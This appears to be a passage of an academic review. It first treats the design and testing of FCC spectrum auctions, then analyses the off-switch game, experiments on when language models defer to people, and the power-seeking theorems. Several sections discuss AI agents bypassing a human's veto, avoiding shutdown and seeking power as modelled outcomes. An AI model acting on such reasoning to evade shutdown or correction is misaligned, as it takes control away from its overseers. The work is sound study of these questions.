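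Some of the useful theory was closer to a rough calculation than a theorem. The FCC had to decide how much each new bid should exceed the last, and small steps would make the auction slow. Milgrom pointed out that a large step gives a licence to the wrong bidder only when the two highest bidders' values are less than a step apart, and the loss is then at most one step. The chance of a mistake and its size both grow with the step, so the expected loss grows with the square of the step. For a 10 per cent step, the expected loss is about 1 per cent. Most of the economists were convinced, but the FCC and the companies were still wary, and the FCC tied the size of the step to the amount of bidding.

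### Testing the rules and the software together

Plott (1997), in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*, describes how experimenters helped at each stage, from first discussing the rules to managing the first auctions. In the laboratory, the experimenter tells each volunteer what a licence is worth to them. Nobody knows what a licence is worth to a real company, so the laboratory is the only place to check directly whether the right bidder won.

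Some early experiments used an auction in which the price rises steadily and bidders drop out. Volunteers often stayed in merely to make a rival pay more, and risked winning something they did not want. Hiding who was still bidding reduced this, but if everyone sat in one room, the click of a key could give that away. Alexandrova and Northcott report that the effect of one rule tended to depend on the other rules and on details like this, and theorists usually couldn't predict how. So each time the designers made a significant change, they had to test the whole auction again.

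These tests had three stages. Students at the California Institute of Technology first took part in mock auctions on the FCC's software. The experimenters then paid the same students to try to wreck the auction, for example by withdrawing and starting to bid again. Finally, the experimenters used a second program to repeat the FCC program's calculations on the mock auction data and looked for discrepancies. Shortly before the first sale, according to Caltech, Plott found that the bidding software was flawed, which no theorem about bidders would have revealed, and supplied a manual backup system.

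Plott's team had also found in experiments that the time between rounds made little difference to efficiency, so the FCC could speed up the real auction without much worry.

### How well did the auctions work?

The first sale, in July 1994, took five days and raised $617 million for ten licences, according to an abstract by the economist Peter Cramton in a Penn State bibliography (2020). By 1996 the FCC had held seven auctions, sold several thousand licences and taken bids of about $20 billion. Before the sales, the Congressional Budget Office had forecast $1.3 billion to $5.7 billion and the Office of Management and Budget $12.6 billion, according to *Auctioning the Airwaves*. The Technology Policy Institute's *30 Years of Auctions* (2024) reports more than 100 FCC auctions since 1994, including one that raised $81 billion.

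The $20 billion total overstates how well the early auctions worked. About half of it came from a single sale in 1995–96, the C block, in which small businesses could pay by instalments. The largest winner, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. In *Measuring the Efficiency of an FCC Spectrum Auction*, Fox and Bajari (2013) estimated that selling four large regional licences would have been more efficient than selling the hundreds of small ones offered in the C block.

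Efficiency, meaning that licences go to the companies that value them most, is harder to measure than revenue. The most encouraging evidence of it comes from the second auction of paging licences, which offered six frequency bands in each of five regions. Bidders assembled complete national sets in four of the bands, and similar licences sold for similar prices. Prices in the real auctions also moved much as they had in laboratory auctions that the experimenters knew to be efficient. Alexandrova and Northcott add that companies resold few licences afterwards, which suggests that the right companies had won. But resale is slow and expensive, so some winners may have kept licences that others valued more. The historian of economics Edward Nik-Khah argues that the auctions raised money but failed at their other goals, such as bringing wireless services to rural areas.

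Congress later ordered an independent evaluation. In *Theory, Experiment and the Federal Communications Commission Spectrum Auctions*, Banks, Olson and colleagues trained 150 students and had them bid for ten licences at a time. When the value of each licence did not depend on the others, the FCC's format was almost perfectly efficient. When licences were worth more together, some of its rules reduced efficiency. Relaxing the activity rule, so that bidders kept more of their right to switch, raised efficiency but made the auction longer. An auction with package bids did better in these cases but took much longer.

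Banks and colleagues also report laboratory experiments that conflict with the 1982 theorem. When the item was worth the same to every bidder, open auctions raised less money than sealed-bid ones. The theorem assumes that bidders already allow for the winner's curse. The volunteers did not allow for it enough and lost money in both formats, but they lost less in the open auctions, where they could watch one another bid.

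They also warn of a "dangerous design cycle", in which each new rule gives bidders a new way to manipulate the auction and so leads to another rule. For instance, the activity rule encouraged companies to "park" by bidding on licences they did not want, so that they could keep the right to bid later on the ones they wanted.

### Who should get the credit?

*Analyzing the Airwaves Auction* (McAfee and McMillan, 1996) gives game theory much of the credit for the FCC's airwaves auction. It says the FCC chose a new format over familiar ones because theorists predicted more competitive bidding and a better match of licences to companies. Milgrom and Wilson won the 2020 Nobel prize in economics partly for "inventions of new auction formats" (Teytelboym, 2021, *Discovering Auctions*).

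The participants' more recent claims for theory are modest. Milgrom thinks designers need experiments and practical judgement as well. McAfee and colleagues call theory "a guide, not a destination". They write that the economists used it to work out which factors mattered most, and that their job was never to prove that some auction was the best possible.

The philosopher Francesco Guala compares this kind of work to engineering. In *On the Robustness of Economic Models*, Guala and Salanti (2002) use the example of a laser. Physicists can say what every laser needs, such as a source of energy and a pair of mirrors, but someone has to find materials and an arrangement that work. In an auction, even where the buyers sit can change the outcome. Guala and Salanti argue that agreement among models cannot settle such matters, because nobody knows in advance what effect the details missing from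 all the models will have.

Alexandrova asked in *Connecting economic models to the real world* (2006) whether economic models identify causes that keep the same tendency wherever they operate. She and Northcott argue that the auction designers could not assume this, because the rules interacted so much. On their account, auction models supplied templates of the kind she later described with Odenbaugh, such as "open auctions prevent the winner's curse under conditions …". Designers fill in the conditions, which need not be the model's assumptions. The evidence from a working auction supports only the completed claim, which is about one set of rules run on one system.

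Alexandrova and Northcott accept that the FCC could not have designed its auction without auction theory, but they conclude that the auction's success is no evidence that the theory is true. That seems too strong. As theorists had expected, the format worked well in the laboratory when licences were not complements, and close substitutes sold for similar prices in the real auctions. The theory was accurate where its assumptions were nearly true. Designers could not tell from the theory how much accuracy they would lose where the assumptions were further from the truth, as they were for many of the licences.

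A theorem about which optimal agents resist shutdown could likewise supply a template to test on trained agents. But the auction designers had an advantage, because when bidders did not behave as the models assumed, the FCC could add a rule that pushed them to do so. It could also rehearse the whole sale with students beforehand at little cost.

Success in one country did not guarantee it in the next. In *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, Klemperer (2002) notes that many auctions have gone very badly, including some that leading academic economists helped design. In 2000, nine bidders entered a Swiss ascending auction for four mobile-phone licences. The weaker ones gave up in the face of established companies, and the government let others bid jointly, which left four bidders for the four licences and no reason for them to outbid one another. The government tried to postpone the sale,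 but its own rules prevented this, and the licences sold for a fifteenth of what it had hoped. This happened even though the Swiss had the same theory as the Americans and six years of American experience to draw on. Theorists could supply designs worth trying, but whether a design worked depended on all of its rules and on who bid. Designers found out whether it worked by testing the complete design under conditions close to those of the sale.

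## Does the proof that an uncertain AI accepts shutdown survive a change of assumptions?

The off-switch game is a small model of a robot that decides whether to let a person switch it off. Alignment theorists have several times changed one of its assumptions and redone the proof. They use this method more often than experiments like the auction designers' mock sales.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) responds to an argument that capable machines will resist shutdown. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it while switched off, so if it plans well, it has a reason to protect its switch, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Earlier attempts to remove this reason had at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The paper instead considers a robot that pursues whatever a particular person wants but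 is unsure what that is.

### The game and the proof

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. U may be negative, and the robot knows only how likely each value is. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human. This yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can wait, telling the human what it plans and letting her decide. This yields U if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.

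Both players want to maximise the human's utility. She knows U but cannot write her preferences down for the robot. Suppose for now that she never makes a mistake, so she lets the robot act whenever U is at least 0 and otherwise switches it off. Waiting then yields the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as much as the robot would get by acting or by switching itself off. The same must be true on average:

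E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

If the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

Suppose a household robot is thinking of painting the kitchen yellow. It believes this is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Painting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner will stop the robot if she hates yellow. The difference of 4 is the average harm that her veto prevents.

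The proof requires the owner's decision to depend on U. If a coin toss decided whether the robot went ahead, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to paint. So the robot has a reason to accept shutdown by its owner, but not shutdown that happens by chance.

The robot also has to be uncertain. If it knew that she would love a yellow kitchen, waiting and painting would be equally good as long as she never made a mistake. Any chance that she would wrongly stop it would make painting better.

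### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether or not she would like the result. Waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, or 6 − 10e. Painting is still worth 2, so the robot stops deferring once e exceeds 0.4. Because the possible gain and loss are equal here, the robot defers only to someone who is wrong less often than its own plan would be. If it were 99 per cent sure that she would like the yellow paint, it would ignore anyone who was wrong more than 1 per cent of the time.

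Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. To study when a robot should defer, they assume that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The human lets the robot act with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to her and a larger β means she is more erratic. When β is 5, she approves an action worth 10 about 88 per cent of the time and an action worth 1 about 55 per cent of the time.

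They also assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is then

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is how quickly her chance of approving rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her decisions respond strongly to U. The second term is what the robot would lose by waiting if her interventions were random.

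A designer who took the formula as a reason to make the robot as unsure as possible would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. A robot that is much less sure than it should be cannot tell which actions are worth proposing, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

The bell curve and the formula for mistakes were probably chosen to keep the math manageable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) replaces them with arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of error. It finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probabilities that the human decides correctly in each case.

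Their result implies that waiting is better than acting when the harm that the human would rightly prevent is larger than the benefit that she would wrongly prevent. Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, and the human blocks 20 per cent of good actions and 60 per cent of bad ones. Her wrong vetoes lose 0.95 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.9 on average, and her correct ones save 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3. The robot should therefore wait, even though she is wrong 21 per cent of the time and its own plan is bad only 5 per cent of the time.

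So the argument for deferring does not depend on the bell curve or on one formula for the human's mistakes, but deference is no longer guaranteed once the human can make them. Predicting whether a robot will defer requires knowing what it believes about all five quantities.

### A human who knows less than the AI

In the models so far, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. But shutdown matters most for very capable systems, which may know a great deal that their users don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets each player see only part of the situation.

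In one of their examples, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code for the job, which is either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

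| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. Over the four combinations, the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The user can now infer from a request for approval that the code is modern, so she can safely agree on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0. On average, the user benefits from the assistant sometimes bypassing her, even though she makes no mistakes.

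Part of the original result survives. Garber and colleagues prove that when the human knows everything the AI knows, even if she doesn't know everything about the situation, the two have a best joint plan in which the AI always waits. When the AI knows everything she knows, including what she wants, it never needs to wait.

Garber and colleagues show that the AI can wait less often when the human knows more. In a variant of the file example, the system might be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the user can see only the first digit, the assistant should wait with either type of code, but if she can see the whole number, it should wait with one type and run the other without asking.

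Letting the AI send messages can have a similar effect. In another example, the AI sees one of three situations. Two are rare and mistakes in them are serious, while the third is common. If the AI cannot send any information, its best plan is to wait in all three. If it can choose between two messages, Garber and colleagues conclude that it should use them to tell the rare situations apart, and act without asking in the common one. With three messages, it can report exactly what it sees and again always wait. The rare situations can be arbitrarily rare, so going from one possible message, which carries no information, to two could take the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting.

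With their exact payoffs, always waiting in fact does equally well in the two-message case, because the AI can use one message for both the common situation and one of the rare ones. Slightly increasing one payoff breaks the tie in favour of acting, so their general claim stands. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

Garber and colleagues argue that an AI that avoids shutdown only when this serves the human's interests is still a concern, because the payoffs in a model may leave out some of what people care about. That seems right, and it is a serious problem for the proof, since people want an off switch largely in case the AI is wrong about what is good for them.

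### Learning what the human wants

The original game does not model how the robot forms its beliefs. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first sends the robot a list of comparisons, for example that she prefers a risotto with more butter to one with less. The robot uses the list to estimate her tastes, then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep the old one or ask her. Because her discernment is limited, her choice between two recipes she likes almost equally is partly random.

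The original pattern still holds. An uncertain robot always does best by deferring if her judgement is perfect. If her judgement is imperfect, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, and an uncertain one defers only if its estimates favour deferring. Benavoli and colleagues find much the same when she calls both recipes acceptable because the choice is close, and when she has several competing standards, such as taste and health, although in the second case the robot sometimes has no clearly best option.

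The result is less secure if asking is inconvenient. A robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to someone with perfect judgement. An uncertain robot asks only if it expects the answer to be worth more than the inconvenience. In the kitchen example, asking is worth 4 more than painting at once, so the robot will ask unless doing so is very inconvenient. If it were 99 per cent sure, asking would be worth only 0.1 more, and a small inconvenience would stop it from asking.

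Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. They conclude that designers should avoid models that provide no measure of uncertainty. But the programmers wrote the rule for deciding when to defer, so the simulations don't show that a system would learn such a rule in training.

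Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a little human error can stop a confident robot from deferring. In its example, an AI assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. There is a 90 per cent chance that she would like the hotel, in which case the booking is worth 45 on average. If her answer is always right, asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

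Now suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent, this is less than the 40 Rob would expect from booking without asking, so he won't ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their proof to a theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. Neth points out that deferring is different from receiving information. At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice's answer, but it will book the hotel whatever she says.

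The theorem about free information itself assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may reasonably avoid information that could mislead it. Exact revision also, in general, requires more computation than any real machine can perform, so a sensible machine would allow for the chance that it will revise its beliefs incorrectly.

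These points are weaker against the original game than against the general theorem. If the human never errs and her decision takes effect automatically, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives whatever U turns out to be. This argument doesn't require the agent to maximise expected utility or revise its beliefs. Neth's objection applies when the human's answer might be wrong, or when the robot hears her answer and then makes the final choice itself. He acknowledges that it matters whether her answer takes effect automatically.

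Neth's more important conclusion is that if people sometimes give misleading answers, designers have to give the robot reasonable initial beliefs about what people want. That is probably as hard as specifying a correct goal, and the off-switch game was meant to help designers who cannot do that. Neth imagines a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough that people would approve, it won't ask them. The size of the possible harm could itself be a reason to ask, as in the example of the rare disasters, but only if the robot realises how bad an orange sky might be. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an earlier result by Ryan Carey that a robot with wrong initial beliefs about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even in this framework.

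A robot may also become more confident over time as it gets better at predicting what its owner wants, and it would then have less reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a single decision and assume that the robot can learn about U only from the human's use of the switch. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. Even without such a plan, a household robot that watches its owner for a year might go from 60 to 99 per cent sure about the yellow paint, and the error rate it tolerates would fall from 40 to 1 per cent.

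### What remains

The table sorts the assumptions by what happens when a theorist drops one of them and, unless stated otherwise, keeps the rest.

| Assumption dropped | Does the robot always do at least as well by waiting? |
| --- | --- |
| Its beliefs follow a bell curve | Yes |
| The human has only one standard of value | Yes, in the sense that no other option is clearly better |
| The human knows everything relevant | Yes, if she knows everything the robot knows |
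| The robot maximises expected utility | Yes, if her decision takes effect automatically |
| The robot is uncertain what she wants | Yes, but acting or switching itself off may be just as good |
| The human never errs | No, it depends on her errors, the stakes and the robot's confidence |
| The human knows everything the robot knows | No, acting without asking can be better for both |
| Asking is free | No, a confident robot may not ask |
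| The robot aims at what she wants | No, her decision may tell it nothing about its own goal |

The part of the proof that survives is a robust theorem in Levins's sense. An agent that aims only at what a person wants does at least as well by letting her decide, provided that she knows everything the agent knows and makes no mistakes, and that asking her loses nothing. A looser version covers cases where she is fallible or knows less. An agent that would otherwise act will wait if it expects the harm her veto prevents to outweigh the good it blocks plus whatever is lost by asking. In the file example, the user's veto would only block useful legacy code, so the assistant runs that code without asking.

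The looser version is useful because it lists what a designer has to check, but it does not guarantee that an AI will accept shutdown. It is also close to a definition of sensible decision-making, so it is unsurprising that so many variants are consistent with it.

The model leaves out human error and unequal knowledge, which are likely to matter a great deal for a very capable AI. Such an AI would know many things its user doesn't and might have good reason to think her mistaken. A theorist could defend the perfect human and the equal knowledge as Galilean assumptions, like the missing air in the falling-ball formula, but that formula is accurate only when air has little effect, as it does on a bowling ball but not on a feather.

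Almost all of the variants also keep the substantial assumption that the agent aims at what the human wants and treats her decisions as evidence about what that is. Agreement among them therefore cannot support that assumption, for the reason Orzack and Sober gave. If training instead gives an agent a fixed goal of its own, its user's decision to switch it off provides no information about that goal. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that agents usually have settled goals, while acknowledging rival views.

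*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the game to several agents and finds that uncertainty can produce deference in particular cases. Other theorists have stopped relying on uncertainty alone. Nayebi's proof about ranked objectives, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), uses a version of Garber and colleagues' game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has the human send an explicit shutdown instruction and requires her preferences about shutdown to be independent of her other preferences. Both approaches require designers to specify part of the goal directly, which the original game was meant to avoid.

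### Tests on trained agents

No published experiment seems to have tested the off-switch prediction directly on trained agents. A direct test would have to vary separately how sure an agent is of what its user wants and how often the user makes mistakes, and let the agent go ahead without approval. With payoffs like those in the kitchen example, an agent that is 60 per cent sure should start bypassing its user when her error rate passes 40 per cent, and a more confident agent should start at a lower error rate.

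Researchers have tested parts of this. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant trained to help people build in Minecraft while unsure what they want to make. People rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. This suggests that developers can train agents to act well while uncertain about a person's goal, but it is evidence about helpfulness rather than shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports trained agents that accept shutdown in a small grid world, but the researchers achieved this by altering the agents' goal. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 63,000 shutdown tests on language models, but the tests did not vary how sure the models were of what their users wanted.

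The closest test on language models is about when to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight models tasks based on records of real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or which of two films a viewer rated more highly. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. The researchers usually told the model how accurate a simple rule had been in similar cases. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, a model should ask whenever it is less than 75 per cent sure of its prediction.

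All eight models asked less often when the stated accuracy was higher, as the off-switch game predicts. But they differed greatly in how sure they had to be to act without asking. One model was as likely to act as to ask when the stated accuracy was 53 per cent. For two others, the estimated figure was above 100 per cent, so they would tend to ask even when certain. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones from the same developer.

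The result is weak evidence for the mechanism in the game. A model could learn to ask when unsure because people in its training text do so, without weighing what its user wants. In the experiment, the human's decision was also correct by definition, so the results could not show how the models would respond to human error, the factor that matters most in the theory. And since the models had no off switch to disable, asking for help did not expose them to shutdown.

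DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to teach the correct rule. Telling GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, about the costs and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct choices from 65 to 87 per cent. They then trained another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on worked examples of the cost calculation. It chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which they had left out of its training. When they removed the stated accuracy, its score fell to about 84 per cent because it made up accuracy figures. An agent deciding whether to check with its user before doing something unusual would rarely have a reliable accuracy figure.

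## Do the power-seeking theorems say anything about trained agents?

The power-seeking theorems concern agents that might have almost any goal, unlike the off-switch game, in which the robot wants whatever its owner wants. They grew out of the *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals will pursue many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro defended this thesis informally in 2008, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. For example, a machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips can both use money and computers, and neither can finish its work if somebody switches it off.

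Sceptics replied that the worry about power-seeking AI projects human ambitions onto machines. Turner and colleagues tried to make the question precise by asking what optimal policies do for most reward functions. Hardly anyone disputes their proofs, but people disagree about whether trained agents resemble the agents in the proofs, and about how much of the case for worrying about AI the proofs support.

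### Power, and a vote among reward functions

Imagine an agent in a hallway with two doors. One leads to a shutdown state, and the other leads to a room from which the agent can move to any of three end states. It can never leave the shutdown state or any of the end states. Every state gives the agent some reward for each turn it spends there, and the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. The reward for each of the four final states is chosen independently at random between 0 and 1.

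Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there. In symbols,

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the discounted total reward that an optimal agent collects from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into an average per turn. Power is 0.5 in the shutdown state, where the agent gets the average of one random draw, and 0.75 in the room, where it can pick the best of three draws.

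In the theorems, "most reward functions" refers to a count of the ways to assign the same rewards to different final states. For example, any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the room's final states gets it in the other 18, so the room is the better choice in 18 assignments and shutdown in 6. An action is optimal for most reward functions if, whatever the starting rewards, it is the better choice in at least as many assignments as the alternative.

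The proof works without computing an optimal policy. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of the first end state in the room turns each arrangement where shutdown is best into a different one where the room is best. The room must therefore be best in at least as many arrangements as shutdown. The same swap works with the other two end states, which is why the margin here is three to one. Since all four rewards come from the same distribution, shutdown is best in 1 case out of 4.

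This argument works when the options behind one door contain a copy of the options behind the other, meaning that they match after some states swap labels. Shutdown is usually a single final state, while staying on usually leaves many, so Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, dying at once leads to one game-over screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards to those outcomes, including ones unrelated to the game's score, make it optimal to avoid the ghost.

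The result depends on how much the agent values future reward. An agent that cares only about its next step would compare the shutdown state with the room itself, and each is equally likely to give more reward.

Keeping options open is also not always optimal. Suppose a one-way street has five parking spaces, and a car can stop in any of them but never reverse. The first space has the most power, because a car there can still reach all the others. But if the spaces have random rewards, a patient driver leaves the first space in 4 cases out of 5. The theorem for patient agents concerns where they end up, so it does not imply that they stay where they have the most options.

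The copies also have to match exactly, and randomness can prevent this. If Pac-Man's ghosts move at random, dying now may lead to one particular final screen for certain, but no way of playing on guarantees any particular screen. The options no longer match, so the proof does not apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to satisfy. Exact matching looks like an assumption made to keep the proof tractable, since a little randomness would hardly make most agents indifferent to survival.

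### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises an objection that is harder to dismiss. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep.

Suppose ten of the thirteen final states are in Dreamland, and every final state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The best state then has a 10 in 13 chance of being in Dreamland, so the agent goes there about 77 per cent of the time. The same reasoning that implied agents would resist shutdown now implies that most will retire voluntarily.

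Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad choices. They can accept the prediction, but then designers can remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much the same and treat them like a single shutdown state. But then the number of states, which the original argument relied on, is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

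Turner had already answered a related worry, that a modeller could turn one state into a million by describing it more finely. In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, he argues that the modeller can't choose the states, because the agent's design and its environment's dynamics determine them. This argument doesn't cover Thorstad's example, in which the designers actually build the extra states.

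These odds depend on whether the agent values those states independently. If it values all ten dream states alike, they share a single random draw, and it enters Dreamland in 1 case out of 4, just as often as it would enter a single shutdown state. Likewise, if the room's three end states differ only in wall colour, and the agent does not care about colour, shutdown is best in 1 case out of 2.

The argument for shutdown avoidance therefore also needs the premise that the agent's goal distinguishes among the outcomes of staying on much more than among the outcomes of shutting down. This is plausible for many goals. For an agent whose goal is to make paperclips, it matters what the agent makes while it is running, but differences between the outcomes of shutting down matter little. But this premise comes from thinking about particular goals, and counting states does not establish it.

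### Dropping optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, was the first attempt to get closer to trained agents. It assumes that the agent is *retargetable* rather than optimal. A way of making decisions is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead it to favour the first set, swapping some of those settings leads it to favour the second. If n different swaps always work, at least n times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first.

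Quite crude agents meet this condition. Suppose Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 5 often misses the best one, but no order makes it more likely to die than to survive. In the two orders where death is worth 0, it always survives. In the other four, it survives half the time. An agent that chooses death whatever the values are is not retargetable, so the theorem does not cover it.

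The result also depends on whether the swaps redirect the agent's final outcome or only its next action. Suppose a game character has five possible moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If training attaches rewards to the moves themselves, most arrangements of those rewards favour one of the other four, and the character dies. But if training attaches rewards to where the character ends up, most arrangements require it to survive first, so it climbs down. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents trained on moves less worrying but also less useful.

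Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no change in the rewards for treasure could redirect it to another room. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If the key in the first room is worth more than the sword, the agent trained by this algorithm stays in that room, and swapping the two rewards makes it leave. They speculate that better training methods are generally easier to redirect, and will therefore produce agents with stronger tendencies to seek power.

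The new assumption is easier to test than optimality. An engineer can train the same network on different arrangements of rewards and check whether its behaviour changes to match. Some systems would fail this test, such as a network that only imitates people and so has no reward to change. Language-model agents seem very easy to redirect, since the same agent will fix a billing error or plan a holiday depending on its instructions.

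But the proof still weights every arrangement of settings equally. Nobody writes instructions by shuffling values among all possible outcomes, and a company that trains an agent tries to avoid most of the arrangements the theorem counts.

### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses this problem by counting only *training-compatible* goals, those for which everything the agent did in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both training-compatible. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

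Now suppose the agent reaches a new state where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't get back to any state it visited in training. Its training didn't depend on the rewards of the new states, so swapping those rewards among the states always gives a goal that still fits the training. The swapping argument therefore works as before. If carrying on gives a sufficiently patient agent n states that it can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour carrying on. With three such states, that is at least three quarters.

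Krakovna and Kramar also represent shutdown differently. In their model the shutdown state gives its reward once, while in Turner and colleagues' model it does so on every turn. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent can either shut down or settle in any of three other states one step away. Settling in a state is worth ten times that state's reward, so a shutdown state that gives its reward once is the best choice only if that reward is more than ten times the highest of the other three. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, this happens in 1 case out of 4,000, compared with 1 in 4 if shutdown gives its reward on every turn. Neither version is clearly right for a language-model agent, since nobody has specified what being off is worth to it.

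Krakovna and Kramar no longer assume that the agent's goal is the training reward, or that every reward function counts equally. Instead, they assume that the agent learns some goal and that training picks it at random from the compatible ones. They also require the agent to be patient, its rewards never to be negative, the environment to be finite, and the new situation to be cut off from everything seen in training. They still assume that the agent acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned. *The Veto Variable* concludes that they have replaced some idealizations with others.

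The random choice of goal is the hardest assumption to believe. A goal picked at random would give unrelated rewards to everything the agent had not yet seen, so an agent trained on a thousand mazes would behave arbitrarily in the next one. Trained networks often cope well with new mazes. Even the CoinRun agent's mistake wasn't arbitrary, since it ran competently to the end of the level. Training evidently favours some compatible goals over others, and the theorem doesn't show whether the favoured ones include accepting shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar describe their assumptions as simplifications and ask other researchers to investigate how likely they are to hold.

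### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad has two other objections. The first, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems support a different claim from the one needed to argue that AI threatens humanity. That argument requires agents that seek enough power to disempower people permanently. In the theorems, seeking power only means seeking to be well placed to achieve one's goals, which even an agent that wants to save the whales would do. Thorstad would find more money useful for many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

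Turner and colleagues offer the stronger statement, that very patient agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, only as a conjecture. The objection is therefore strongest against people who cite the theorems as a proof that AI will take over. Thorstad agrees that shutdown avoidance matters to the wider argument, because it counters the claim that we could simply switch off a dangerous system. But shutdown avoidance does not explain why the system would become dangerous.

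The remaining objection is that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about what it will do. Thorstad supposes that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. If he adds blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, a crime gets the highest value in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four acts, but the longer list doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

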